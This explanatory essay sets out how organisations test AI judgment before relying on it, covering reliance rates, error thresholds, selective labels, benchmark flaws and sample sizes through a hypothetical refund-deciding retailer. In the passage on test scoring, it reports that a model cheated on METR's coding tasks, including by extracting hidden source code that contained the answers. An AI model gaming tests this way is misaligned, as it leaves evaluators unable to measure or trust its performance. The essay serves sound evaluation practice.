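# How organisations can test and verify AI judgment before they trust it

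## What it means to trust an AI's judgment

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions and, increasingly, to make them, such as which loan applications to approve, which scans a radiologist should read first and which customers to refund. Some systems are statistical models that turn a fixed set of data into a score. Others are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions or draft documents in ordinary prose. All make mistakes, and a wrong output often looks exactly like a right one. An organisation that acts on these outputs therefore has to find out how often they are wrong, in which cases, and whether anyone would notice. Engineers and psychologists worked on this problem in cockpits, control rooms and clinics for decades before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from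 their work.

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund claims a month. Clerks decide whether to pay each claim, at a cost of $3 a decision, and get 4% of them wrong, or about 400 a month. A wrong decision costs the retailer $50 on average, whether the clerk paid a claim that the rules exclude or refused a valid one. The retailer is considering using an AI to make these decisions instead. A member of staff can check an AI decision properly, against the order record, the customer's photographs and the refund policy, for $2.

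### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, such as the confidence a manager at the retailer may feel in the AI. Reliance is an action, such as paying or refusing claims based on the AI's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and depends on whether the AI decides claims correctly, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

The usual source for these terms is Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*, a paper about automated systems in general. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) applies that work to lawyers who use AI and explains how trust, an attitude, leads to reliance, an action. Trust combines with other attitudes, such as how risky the task seems and how confident people are in their own skill, to form an intention to rely. People act on that intention only if circumstances allow. Depending on how much time she has, a clerk may accept outputs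 she doubts or redo outputs she believes.

So a high trust score is poor evidence that people are using a system well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people took decisions with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust do not reveal whether people relied on the advice in the right places. Someone can rate a system highly because it agrees with her. Someone else can distrust it and have to use it anyway. The second position seems to be common: Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 54% were wary about trusting AI systems, while 66% used AI regularly. (Using a tool is a looser thing than acting on its output, so the two figures only hint at the gap.)

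Lee and See, as quoted by Williams, define calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". People can trust a system too much or too little. Their trust can also be too general, a problem Lee and See address with the term functional specificity. Trust should match what particular functions of a system can do, because a single level of confidence in the whole will often be wrong for the parts. The retailer's AI might do very well on claims about late delivery, where the courier's record settles the matter, and badly on claims about damaged goods, where the decision depends on a photograph. A manager with one overall opinion of the AI would then trust it too little on late deliveries and too much on damaged goods.

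Because law regulates conduct and not attitudes, Williams leaves trust out of his analysis and asks only whether lawyers' reliance on AI fits the evidence. This approach suits organisations in general. A retailer cannot inspect its clerks' feelings about the AI, but it can record which outputs they accepted and which of those were wrong.

### Assumed trust and earned trust

Assumed trust is reliance on an AI without evidence of how well it performs the task. Earned trust is reliance based on the AI's measured performance on that task, which the organisation withdraws when performance falls.

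An organisation may feel it has evidence for trusting an AI's judgment when it is still only assuming that the judgment is good. Watching the vendor's demonstration, reading that the model scored well on a public mathematics test, or finding it excellent at drafting emails doesn't tell the retailer's managers how often it misjudges a refund claim. Official approval can mislead in the same way. Williams reports that under the New York courts' interim AI policy, approval by the courts' technology division means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular task. Staff who take "approved" to mean "accurate" are therefore assuming something that the approval did not establish.

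With assumed trust, the retailer cannot tell whether the AI is better or worse than the clerks. The AI might be better from its first day and save the retailer money, but if it later became worse than the clerks, the retailer would have no reason to react.

Lawyers already have a rule that resembles earned trust. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) ties the amount of checking a lawyer must do to the tool and the task, and allows less where prior testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams argues that for legal work this testing hardly exists. Published studies measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, by methods too different to compare, and they do not grade how serious the failures are or how easily a lawyer would spot them. In the documents he examined, New York's legal institutions rely instead on compulsory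 training, checklists and signatures certifying that a review took place. These procedures may be worth having, but they do not measure the tool's reliability, so a firm can follow every step and still not know how often its AI invents a case.

### The two rates

A person reviewing AI outputs can over-rely on the AI by accepting a wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Williams describes measuring it, for a given tool on a given task, by how often people accept correct outputs and how often they catch wrong ones (the catch rate).

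Neither rate means much alone. Suppose the retailer's AI decides 9,500 of the month's 10,000 claims correctly and 500 wrongly. A reviewer then approves or reverses each decision. The table compares four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct decisions accepted | Wrong decisions caught | Claims that end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9,500 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Reverses one in ten at random | 8,550 (90%) | 50 (10%) | 8,600 (86%) |
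| Reverses everything | 0 (0%) | 500 (100%) | 500 (5%) |
| Compares each decision with the order record | 9,310 (98%) | 300 (60%) | 9,610 (96.1%) |

The reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and the reviewer who reverses everything scores the opposite. Neither has shown any judgment, because the two rates add up to 100% for any reviewer whose choices don't depend on whether the AI was right. If she reverses a share *q* of the decisions at random, she accepts 1 − *q* of the correct ones and catches *q* of the wrong ones, which add up to 1. Only a sum above 100% is a sign that a reviewer can tell good outputs from bad, as the careful reviewer in the last row clearly can, with a sum of 158%.

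Managers tend to watch the last column, which hides nearly all of this. Approving everything gives 95% correct results, and careful review gives 96.1%. The problem gets worse with a better AI. If the AI erred on only 1% of claims, a reviewer could approve them all unread and still get 99% right, without contributing anything to that accuracy. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about research. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions and eight measured how often people agreed with the AI. They argue that neither measure can establish whether people relied on the AI appropriately, and they regard following all of an accurate system's advice as mere compliance.

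Even the two rates can overstate a reviewer's judgment, because she may accept a correct decision only because she already held the same view. To separate agreement from judgment, about half of the reviewed studies use a method from 2023 in which people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. The researchers count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. One measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right. The other, relative self-reliance, is how often they kept their decision when they began right and the AI was wrong. The method is more exact but also more expensive. At the retailer, each claim would need a full clerk's decision, at $3, before the reviewer saw the AI's output, so the method makes sense for a sample of claims but not for the whole month's.

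Verification, in the strict sense, is checking an output against evidence that does not come from the AI that produced it. Williams separates two kinds of error. An error of commission appears in the output, like an invented court case in a legal brief or a wrong purchase date in the AI's summary of a claim, and a reviewer can look it up. An error of omission is something missing from the output, such as the ruling that decides the legal matter, or the fact that the customer has already had a refund for the same kettle. A reviewer cannot discover the earlier refund by reading only the summary. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That is probably right for a legal brief, but it seems too strong for the retailer, where opening the order record would show the earlier refund in seconds.

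### Whether checking implies distrust

Much of the research on automation treats trust and checking as opposites. On this view, people check a system less as they trust it more, and designers should build systems that deserve enough trust to make checking unnecessary. Managers often think the same way, and take a request to check the AI as a complaint about it.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users to test whether people check a chatbot's answers because they distrust it. The users rated how much they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked its information before acting on it. If distrust were the reason for checking, users with more trust should have checked less, but the correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, which means there was almost no linear relation. About 67% said they double-checked, and about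 37% said they trusted the answers. Some said they usually trusted the chatbot but always checked it anyway. Pyae proposes that verification is a routine, like proofreading, rather than a sign of distrust.

The survey is weak evidence for such a general claim. It drew on volunteers from technology-oriented online communities, about 70% of them students, and measured each attitude with a single question. Such noisy measurement pushes correlations towards zero, so the survey could have produced the same result even if trusting users did check somewhat less. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The data rule out a strong inverse link, but a modest one is still quite possible.

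A commercial survey of 1,000 business decision-makers, carried out for the AI company UnlikelyAI, offers limited support for the same conclusion. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 87% of them said they trusted AI outputs at work, and the recruitment site Onrec reported that 99% spent at least some time each week checking those outputs.

But the argument for routine checking does not really depend on the correlation. Accountants reconcile the books every month without suspecting the bookkeeper, and a retailer can require its staff to check a fixed share of AI decisions however they feel about the AI. That share should depend on evidence, as in the American Bar Association's opinion, where a tool with a good test record on the task needs less checking than one without. The share should not fall to zero, because an organisation that stops checking also stops learning how often the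 AI is wrong, and its trust again rests on assumption instead of evidence.

### How often people check now

Surveys give wildly different answers to this, and most of the difference comes from the questions.

The largest study is by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, who ran it independently with part of the funding from KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm. More than 32,000 of the respondents were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) dates the fieldwork to between November 2024 and January 2025, so the answers describe work with older models. The study found that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. This almost certainly means that two in three had done so at some time, because the study's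 measure of complacent use at work counts everyone who answered "rarely" or more. A worker who had checked 99 outputs out of 100 could therefore be counted. Among students, 76% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, 27% only rarely and 49% sometimes or more often. A summary for Australia by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) gives a workplace figure of 57% for that country, and words the question as having "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy".

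The 66% is not a reliable count of careless people, because someone who usually checks AI output may still have skipped a check at times. In the same study, employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to say that they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%).

ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a company that sells survey data. In the survey, 29% said they verified AI outputs "most of the time", 31% checked only occasionally, and 36% cross-checked with a different AI tool. A second AI provides independent evidence only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's, and two models trained on similar text may well make the same error. In the same survey, 56% said they had made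 a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

These numbers need some caution. ITPro gives no sample size and describes the 26% who reported financial losses as "more than half". Either the figure or the phrase is wrong, so the losses are best ignored. GWI also has an interest in the result, since its founder recommends evidence from real people at scale in the article, and that is roughly what the company sells.

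Smaller polls show how much a question's wording can change the share of people who say they check AI outputs. In a survey of 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly, which sells training, 24% verified an AI-generated answer before proceeding, according to TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*. Salivio (2026), in *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds*, reports that 27% of 75 senior marketing leaders always reviewed AI outputs before use, and that 12% rarely or almost never did. The share was much higher in a survey that asked about time. The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports that 96% of 270 finance leaders surveyed for Datarails, a finance software company, spent at least a tenth of the working day verifying or correcting AI outputs. The 99% in the UnlikelyAI survey reflects an even looser definition of checking, which ranged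 from a quick sense check (18%) to redoing some or all of the task by hand (20%).

These surveys all rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how much they check because checking seems responsible. None of the surveys measured what share of errors the checking caught. A manager who says she verifies most of the time might be opening the source documents or only skimming the prose. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, give reason to doubt that skimming catches many errors.

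Many organisations value human oversight of AI but have not put it fully in place. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) describes research by CIO.com and PwC, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI oversight. In that research, 93% of decision-makers called AI oversight important or critical, but only 7% had it consistently embedded across the organisation. Some 92% of IT leaders were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood the AI's limitations. Staff who do not understand those limitations may not know when to override an output. PwC gives no sample size. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports a similar split in an IBM survey that included 100 AI leaders in the UK. Almost 80% had set aside areas where human oversight was non-negotiable, but 42% said that their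 organisations did not clearly define or consistently apply their guardrails.

The most useful figure on earned trust may come from BSI, the British standards body. It polled more than 850 business leaders, and 32% said their organisation had a process for logging problems and inaccuracies with AI tools. Without such a log, staff may catch and fix wrong outputs every day, but nobody will know how many there were.

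## Deciding how good the AI must be

An organisation that logs its AI's mistakes still has to decide how many it will accept. It does this by setting an acceptance criterion, which is the level of performance, fixed in advance, that an AI must reach before anyone uses its decisions. Each class of decision needs its own criterion, because an error rate tolerable for refunds may be far too high for medical scans. In *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of people who work with AI models, participants agreed that evaluations designed for a model's intended use helped them more than generic ones.

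### Measuring the people who decide now

The retailer's decision is whether to pay or refuse a refund claim, on the same evidence a clerk would have. The criterion also has to cover claims the AI hands back to a clerk. If those claims aren't counted, an AI could meet almost any limit on its error rate by deciding only the easy ones.

The retailer then needs the clerks' error rate. Complaints are a poor measure of it, because a customer who loses a valid claim may complain, but hardly anyone reports a refund they weren't owed. A better method is to draw a random sample of past claims and have experienced staff decide each one again without seeing the clerk's decision. The retailer should later test the AI on claims drawn in the same way, with the same evidence and the same staff judging the results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for comparing AI with human abilities,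 likewise calls for people and AI systems to get the same instructions, response format and tools. It also calls for a representative sample of educated adults, which suits a study of general ability, but the retailer should measure its own clerks on ordinary working days.

Published comparisons often fall short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found comparisons which used small or conveniently chosen samples of people, gave people and models different test items, or did not state uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report the human result with its uncertainty and to disclose important differences between the human and AI tests.

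A human baseline can mislead if the error rate behind it was poorly measured. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food aid programme, state agencies decide who qualifies for benefits and how much they get, which is fairly similar to deciding refund claims. FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported* gives a national error rate of 3.66% for 2014 and 6.3% for 2017. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme, believed the rate rose because measurement had improved, not because the agencies were making more mistakes. Anyone who used the 2014 figure as the human baseline would have held an AI to a standard that the agencies themselves probably never met.

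The definition of an error matters too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*, the rate covered only errors above a set amount, which was $38 in 2017. Any such cut-off has to apply to the AI as well. Some errors also begin before anyone makes a decision. The broadcaster OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports a survey of state agencies in which about equal numbers of mistakes seemed to come from recipients and administrators. An AI given the same wrong information by applicants would presumably repeat many of the same errors.

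### Pricing the errors

Let *c* be the cost of a clerk's decision, *h* the clerks' error rate and *L* the average loss from a wrong decision. A claim decided by a clerk costs the retailer *c* + *hL*, or 3 + 0.04 × 50 = $5. If the AI costs almost nothing to run and nobody checks it, a claim costs *pL*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. The two costs are equal when

*p* = *h* + *c*/*L*

For ordinary claims this break-even rate is 0.04 + 3/50, or 10%. When a mistake costs $1,000, a clerk's decision costs $43 on average, and the AI breaks even at 4.3%. The term *c*/*L* is how far the AI's error rate can exceed the clerks' before the extra mistakes cost more than the saved wages. It shrinks as mistakes become more expensive but never reaches zero, so a retailer that looked only at cost would always accept an AI slightly worse than its clerks.

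The $50 is an average over two kinds of error. Suppose a wrong payment costs the retailer $30, a wrong refusal costs it $70 in complaints and lost business, and the clerks make both equally often. An AI that made four wrong refusals for every wrong payment would cost the retailer an average of $62 per error, and its break-even rate would fall to 5/62, or about 8.1%. Two systems with the same error rate can differ in cost, so the retailer has to count the two kinds of error separately.

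It also matters who bears the loss. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a bad loan mostly hurts the lender, while a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will give too little weight to wrongful refusals. Some decisions also do harm whether or not they are correct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an approach to bail that counts the harm of the outcome, such as a new crime, separately from the harm of bail or detention itself.

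### What the cost calculation leaves out

At an error rate of 10%, the AI would cost the retailer $50,000 a month, the same as the clerks cost now, but wrong decisions would rise from 400 a month to 1,000. If half of them were still wrong refusals, 300 more customers a month would lose money they were owed. The retailer would keep the wages it saved, although those customers never agreed to the risk.

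An average loss also treats reversible and irreversible harm alike. The retailer can repay a customer who appeals, but a court can't give back the days someone spent in jail by mistake. Regulators' risk tiers partly reflect this difference.

An AI can also make errors more often for one group than for others. If it wrongly decided 2% of claims from nine-tenths of customers and 12% from the remaining tenth, its overall error rate would be 3%, which would not show the difference. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city analysed the model for bias and waited until a pilot was complete to decide whether to use it. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that the city had revised the model after tests showed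 biased results. The live pilot still showed biases, including against women, and the city scrapped the system. Testing only for overall accuracy would not have revealed those biases.

For ordinary claims, the retailer sets a limit of 3%. This is below the clerks' 4%, so customers should face fewer mistakes, and the gap leaves some room for error in measuring both rates. But an AI that got 5% of claims wrong would cost $2.50 a claim, half what the clerks cost, so by refusing to use it unchecked the retailer would give up a saving of $25,000 a month. Managers can reasonably disagree about whether the stricter limit is worth that much, but they should have the argument before the test, because a manager who has already bought the system will find it easy to decide that an error rate of 3.8% is close enough to 3%.

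Some organisations never let AI make certain decisions on its own. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed staff at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. One, who led research and development at a printing and design firm, was happy to have AI analyse financial information but would never let it make financial decisions alone. A fixed rule like this makes sense for a firm that makes too few decisions to measure the AI's error rate. Its drawback is that it stays in place however well the AI performs.

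### When nobody agrees on the right answer

An organisation can usually check an AI's decision on a refund claim against the order record. Most hiring and business strategy decisions have no recorded right answer, so the organisation needs another standard to compare the AI with.

The cheapest standard is agreement between judges. A firm gives the same cases to several people separately and measures how far their answers differ, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that 828 senior executives expected expert judgments to vary by about 10%. In an audit of one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters handling the same claim. When experts differ this much, it makes little sense to fail an AI for disagreeing with one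 of them. But agreement only measures consistency, and an AI can be consistently wrong.

A panel gives a firmer standard. Several experts judge each case without seeing the AI's answer or each other's, and the majority view counts as correct. Panels are expensive, and the members may share a prejudice. They also need to make the same kind of judgment as the AI. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against training models to make value judgments from labels that people gave as answers to factual questions. An employer testing an AI that screens job applicants should therefore ask its panel whether to interview each person, not just whether the CV shows five years' experience.

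Later outcomes, such as how well new employees perform, are slow and noisy measures, even though they look like the most objective standard. A strategy with a 60% chance of success will fail four times in ten even if choosing it was right. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that eventual success is a bad measure of an executive's judgment because luck affects it, and that researchers should assess outcomes and justifications separately. Where results take years, he suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence early on. The paper is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested its proposals. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a new employee does well because of the training that came with the job. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that an organisation sees only what happened under the decision it took.

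For hiring, the criterion is probably best based on a panel's judgment of anonymised applications, with later performance as a slower check. Strategy is harder because a company takes perhaps a handful of major strategic decisions a year, far too few to estimate an error rate. An error-rate threshold therefore can't justify leaving those decisions to an AI. Executives can still use its analysis, but they have to judge the reasons for each recommendation.

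### The selective labels problem

Outcomes are also a flawed measure when the decision determines which ones anyone sees. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released him. Employers have the same problem with candidates they turn down.

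D’Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. If the AI would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record for loans that the officer had refused but the AI would have approved.

The missing cases can matter more than all the others. Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. The AI would have refused 50 of those 600, of whom 30 defaulted and 20 repaid, so it makes ten fewer mistakes than the officers on the 600 visible cases. It would also have approved 100 of the 400 applicants whom the officers refused. Its total could therefore be anywhere from 110 fewer mistakes than the officers, if all 100 would have repaid, to 90 more, if all would have defaulted. The lender's records don't show where in that range the true figure lies.

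Training on such records is risky for the same reason. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the resulting model estimates how likely an outcome is only for people whom the human experts had selected, not for people in general. It proposes learning from the experts' own decisions where they are very confident, and from outcomes elsewhere. This makes up for the missing outcomes, but the model may copy any mistake that the experts make consistently.

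*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare people working alone with people who see an AI's recommendation, using a trial in which chance determines which cases come with a recommendation. Suppose a lender randomly splits 2,000 loan applicants into two equal groups. Without the AI's advice, officers approve 600 applicants, of whom 60 default. With it, they approve 650, of whom 70 default. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. Officers approved 580 of these people with the advice and 540 without it, so the advice prevented about 40 wrong refusals and caused about ten wrong approvals. The lender still doesn't know how many good applicants it refused in total, but it can use these differences to decide whether to use the advice. The advice is worth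 using if a bad loan costs less than four times as much as a lost good customer.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. Judges agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their decisions were no more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. In particular, it would more often have required cash bail from people who would not have offended if released. The results show that a recommendation can change decisions without improving them, but they are interim and come from one county, so they are weak evidence about other tools.

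The trial could only set limits on how the formula would have performed alone, because some people it would have released were never released. Judges may also have noticed things at the hearing that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming, in effect, that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Lenders can instead approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse, and accept the losses to get the evidence, but courts can hardly release a random share of the defendants they think dangerous.

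### False precision and gaming

Critics say numerical thresholds give a rough estimate too much authority and tempt people to manipulate it. SNAP supports both complaints. USDA (2026) put the national error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, against a threshold of 6% set by Congress. States at or above the threshold will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits could owe nothing with an error rate of 5.9% and at least $50 million with a rate of 6%, though the difference between those rates may be due to chance. APHSA, an association of the agencies that administer such programmes, has an interest in the matter and warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly.

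OPB reports that states with a 2026 error rate of at least 13.34% may have the payments they owe delayed until the 2030 fiscal year. A state just below that rate could therefore gain temporarily by making more mistakes.

Agencies have also manipulated the figures. Wisconsin's agency admitted in a 2017 settlement that its reviewers, on a consultant's instructions, had found reasons to drop cases containing errors, asked recipients leading questions and given error cases extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the error findings (Justice Department, *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*). The agency had earned performance bonuses based on the resulting figures. USDA (2018) found data problems that needed correcting in 42 states.

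A retailer could easily do the same without meaning to cheat. Suppose the AI gets 36 of 1,000 test claims wrong. That is 3.6%, so it fails. The project team rechecks the 36, decides that eight were debatable, and reports 2.8%. Nobody rechecks the 964 claims marked correct, some of which may also have been wrong. USDA's *SNAP QC Update* counts it as bias to treat error cases differently from the rest after drawing the random sample.

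USDA responded by suspending the annual rates, reviewing every state's system and adding controls, and it resumed publication in June 2018 (USDA 2019). The claim that this restored confidence is the agency's own, and the new penalties give states more reason than before to make their figures look better. Still, the published rate rose after the changes, as one would expect if the earlier figures had understated errors.

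The retailer can take similar precautions. People who gain nothing from a pass should judge the sample, and any second look should cover both correct and incorrect decisions. To avoid false precision, the retailer can report a range around the measured rate and agree beforehand what happens if the range includes 3%. It is reasonable to extend the test under a rule that was already in place, but extending it until the AI happens to pass is another form of gaming. Without a set number, managers who wanted the AI approved could lower the standard without manipulating anything, and nobody could prove it afterwards.

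## Testing the AI before its decisions count

The retailer has set a limit of 3% for ordinary claims and must now find out whether the AI meets it. Vendors usually offer a benchmark score, the model's result on a public set of tasks that developers use to compare models. The score is free and a local test takes weeks, so managers have a reason to settle for the score.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

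No public benchmark contains the retailer's refund policy or its customers' photographs, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well an AI can judge the retailer's refund claims. Scores can also be inaccurate for the tasks a benchmark does cover. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, audited two leading coding benchmarks in 2026 and then withdrew its support for both.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, then hidden automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required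 a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes. Others checked for features that the description didn't include.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that hadn't been trained on the answers might fail all of them, which would limit its score to about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models had been trained on the answers, because the problems come from public code that developers use as training material. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some tasks. A higher score might therefore mean only that a model had memorised more of the answers.

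OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Within months it had audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or the tests may have accepted an incomplete fix, which reviewers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

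The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that the model tended to fail. It could find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it probably missed most of the wrong answers that passed. Benchmarks are still useful for deciding which models are worth testing.

### Past cases with fresh answers

A local test starts with past claims that the vendor has never seen. The retailer draws them at random from recent months so that they resemble the claims the AI will face. It also removes anything that gives away the answer, such as a record that the clerk paid the refund, because an AI can score well by copying the clerk.

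The clerks' decisions can't serve as the answer key because 4% of them are wrong. A perfect AI would disagree with those 4% and exceed a 3% limit, while an AI that copied every mistake would score 100%. The experienced staff who measured the clerks' error rate therefore have to judge these claims too, again without seeing anyone else's decision. Similarly, in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and each formed a view before reading the automated analysis.

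The judges also have to be very accurate. If they got 1% of claims wrong, regardless of whether the AI was right, an AI with a true error rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of almost 3%. Having two people judge each claim separately, with a third to settle disagreements, should remove most of these mistakes.

The retailer should write down the scoring rules before anyone sees a result. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

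METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

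A fixed rule stops the tester from choosing the figure they like best. But METR had a rule and still didn't trust the result, so the retailer should also look at how the AI reached a sample of its answers. If the AI refused a claim only because it had found the clerk's refusal in the file, the retailer has learned nothing about its judgment, even if the refusal was correct.

### How many cases

Suppose the AI decides all *n* test claims correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a faultless run would happen only 5% of the time, so

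(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided they had more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below 5%.

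For a 3% limit the rule gives 100 claims, and the exact formula gives 99. A test of 99 claims with no errors allowed would protect the retailer from a bad AI, but it would also reject most good ones. An AI with a true error rate of 2% would pass only 13.5% of the time, because 0.98⁹⁹ is 0.135. An AI would need an error rate of about 0.2% to pass four times in five.

Managers who see a promising AI fail because of one mistake will want to try again with new claims. But if an AI with a 3% error rate has a 5% chance of passing one test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A better solution is a larger test that allows some errors. The table shows the most errors that can be allowed while giving an AI with a 3% error rate no more than a 5% chance of passing.

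| Test claims | Errors allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 13.5% | 37% |
| 400 | 6 | 31% | 89% |
| 1,600 | 36 | 79% | Over 99% |

To be confident that the AI's true error rate is below 3%, the retailer needs to find no more than 36 errors in 1,600 claims, a measured rate of 2.25% or lower. An AI with a true rate of 3% would make 48 errors on average and would rarely make as few as 36. An AI with a true rate of 2% would average 32, so it would usually pass.

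Having two people each judge 1,600 claims at $3 per claim would cost $9,600. By the earlier assumptions, an unchecked AI with a 2% error rate would save the retailer $40,000 a month, so the test would pay for itself in about a week. A firm that makes only 50 such decisions a month would need 32 months to collect the cases, so it would have to set a looser limit or keep people in charge.

The calculation assumes that each claim is a separate piece of evidence. Forty claims about the same faulty kettle are closer to one case than to forty, because an AI that gets one right will probably get them all right.

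### Repeated runs and different kinds of claim

A large language model can give different answers to the same question, so the retailer should run some of the claims several times. Suppose two AIs both have an error rate of 2%, but one has a 2% chance of getting any claim wrong on each run and the other always gets the same 2% of claims wrong. A single run would show about the same error rate for both. After five runs, the first AI will have given at least one wrong answer on about 10% of claims, while the second will have repeated its original answers every time.

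The difference matters because the retailer can easily correct random errors. If it ran the first AI three times and took the majority answer, the error rate would fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Repeating the runs would not help with the second AI, which makes the same errors each time. Random errors also give customers a way to cheat. Someone who submitted the same invalid claim ten times would have an 18% chance that the first AI paid at least once.

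Testing the AI repeatedly on the same cases shows how consistent it is on those cases, but doesn't increase the sample size. Running 100 claims 16 times each still gives a sample of 100.

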